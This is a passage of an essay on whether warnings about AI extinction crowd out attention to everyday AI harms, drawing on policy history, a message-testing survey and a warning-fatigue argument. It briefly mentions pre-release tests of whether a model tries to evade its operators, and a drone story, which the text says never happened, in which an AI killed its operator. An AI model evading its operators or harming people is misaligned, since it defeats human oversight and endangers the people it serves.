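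Crowding out is more plausible in lawmaking than in newspapers, because lawmakers' time is more limited than newspapers' space. But the executive order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023, after that year's warnings, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections, among other subjects. These were only bills, though, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025.

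The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that a global summit should deal with global risks, and that national governments and existing international bodies could better handle the others. That division is reasonable if those governments and bodies do address them.

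*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from threats such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The paper also objects that wealthy countries choose which risk counts as the most important, while people elsewhere live with the immediate consequences, such as the misinformation campaigns Kenya had before chatbots existed. American and British evidence can't answer this objection, because a harm that rich countries hardly covered in the first place won't show up as a fall in their coverage.

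The record from 2026 is too short to judge whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns. Bode wrote on 24 September, only 16 days after the thread, that no public-interest regulation had passed. If he was right, no extinction law had passed in place of laws on deepfakes or jobs, though extinction had taken up some of the senators' time. No published count seems to compare bills on deepfakes, child safety and jobs from before and after the thread.

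Some of the proposals would help with both kinds of risk. Common Dreams quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen calling for mandatory safeguards and a "comprehensive testing regime". Before a model is released, testers can check whether it encourages teenagers to harm themselves and whether it tries to evade its operators. Testing would not protect jobs, because a model can pass every safety test and still replace the truck driver in Minnesota. If attention to extinction crowds any other concern out of the law, it is most likely to be job loss.

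### Could everyday harms crowd out extinction?

Stories about jobs and children might also leave the risk of extinction with too little attention. Trippenbach and colleagues provide the most relevant data, from 1,063 Americans surveyed on 20 and 21 October 2025.

The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Counting these picks gives a ranking of the messages. Because participants have to choose, they can't rate every message highly.

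Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons had modest appeal. Inequality and mental health were among the weaker themes. Existential risk came last, ranking worst or second worst in most groups, though it reached fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, which shows how much the wording of a single message matters when a theme has only three.

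The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are campaigning and advocacy organisations, and wrote the paper to help campaigners mobilise the public. They take extinction risk seriously and want governments to reduce it. They argue that public pressure over jobs and children could win independent audits, legal liability and safety testing, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that this might fail if politicians stop at something easy, such as an age limit for chatbots.

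The results don't show crowding out, because a message can come last in a forced choice and still persuade people. They suggest that extinction would be a weak theme for getting Americans to sign a petition even if nobody had heard of AI taking jobs. The search data are consistent with this, since interest in extinction was already very low before the suicide stories appeared and had little room to fall.

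The survey also came almost a year before Coxon's thread. It measured which message people found compelling, not which they would share or stop to read, so a theme can do badly in the survey and very well on X. Job loss had a separate weakness as a theme, because people in focus groups cared deeply about it but seldom saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### What false alarms do to trust

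Exaggerated warnings could make people less willing to believe later, accurate ones, even without drawing attention away from them. Researchers call this warning fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect.

Suppose a reader can't tell whether a source is careful, with 80% of its warnings true, or careless, with only 20% true. If both seem equally likely, the reader should give its first warning a 50% chance of being true. If that warning turns out false, the source is probably careless, and the reader should give the next one a 32% chance. After a second false alarm, the chance falls to about 24%.

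The effect of that fall depends on how burdensome the recommended precaution is. A minor precaution against a serious danger is still well worth taking at 24%. But if the precaution is 30% as bad as the harm it prevents, it is worth taking only when the chance of that harm is above 30%, so the reader should take it after one false alarm but not after two. Lost trust would therefore do most damage to warnings that recommend burdensome measures, such as a pause in AI development.

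A false warning does more damage if readers treat everyone who warns about AI as a single source. Someone who believed the story of the drone that killed its operator, then learned that it never happened, might discount a careful test report from people who had nothing to do with the story.

No study seems to have measured whether alarming warnings about AI crowd out accurate safety concerns, and the indirect evidence is mixed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Three years of warnings without a catastrophe don't seem to have reduced concern. But the survey didn't measure trust in the people giving the warnings, and real incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face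 may have offset any fatigue.

People can also believe a warning and do nothing about it. In the Yahoo News/YouGov survey in which 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, thinks vague warnings make this worse. She complained that Coxon had offered no documents or specific incidents, and predicted that his thread would more likely create anxiety than change. A friend had asked her what to do about the impending apocalypse, and Forlini thought everyone should be asking that.

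It is unusually hard to say when an extinction warning has turned out false. Coxon mentioned the end of the decade, so many people will reasonably treat 2031 as a test. But Hubinger puts the chance at more than 10%. If the true figure were 10%, humanity would survive nine times out of ten, and most of the people who then called his warning a false alarm would be misreading him.
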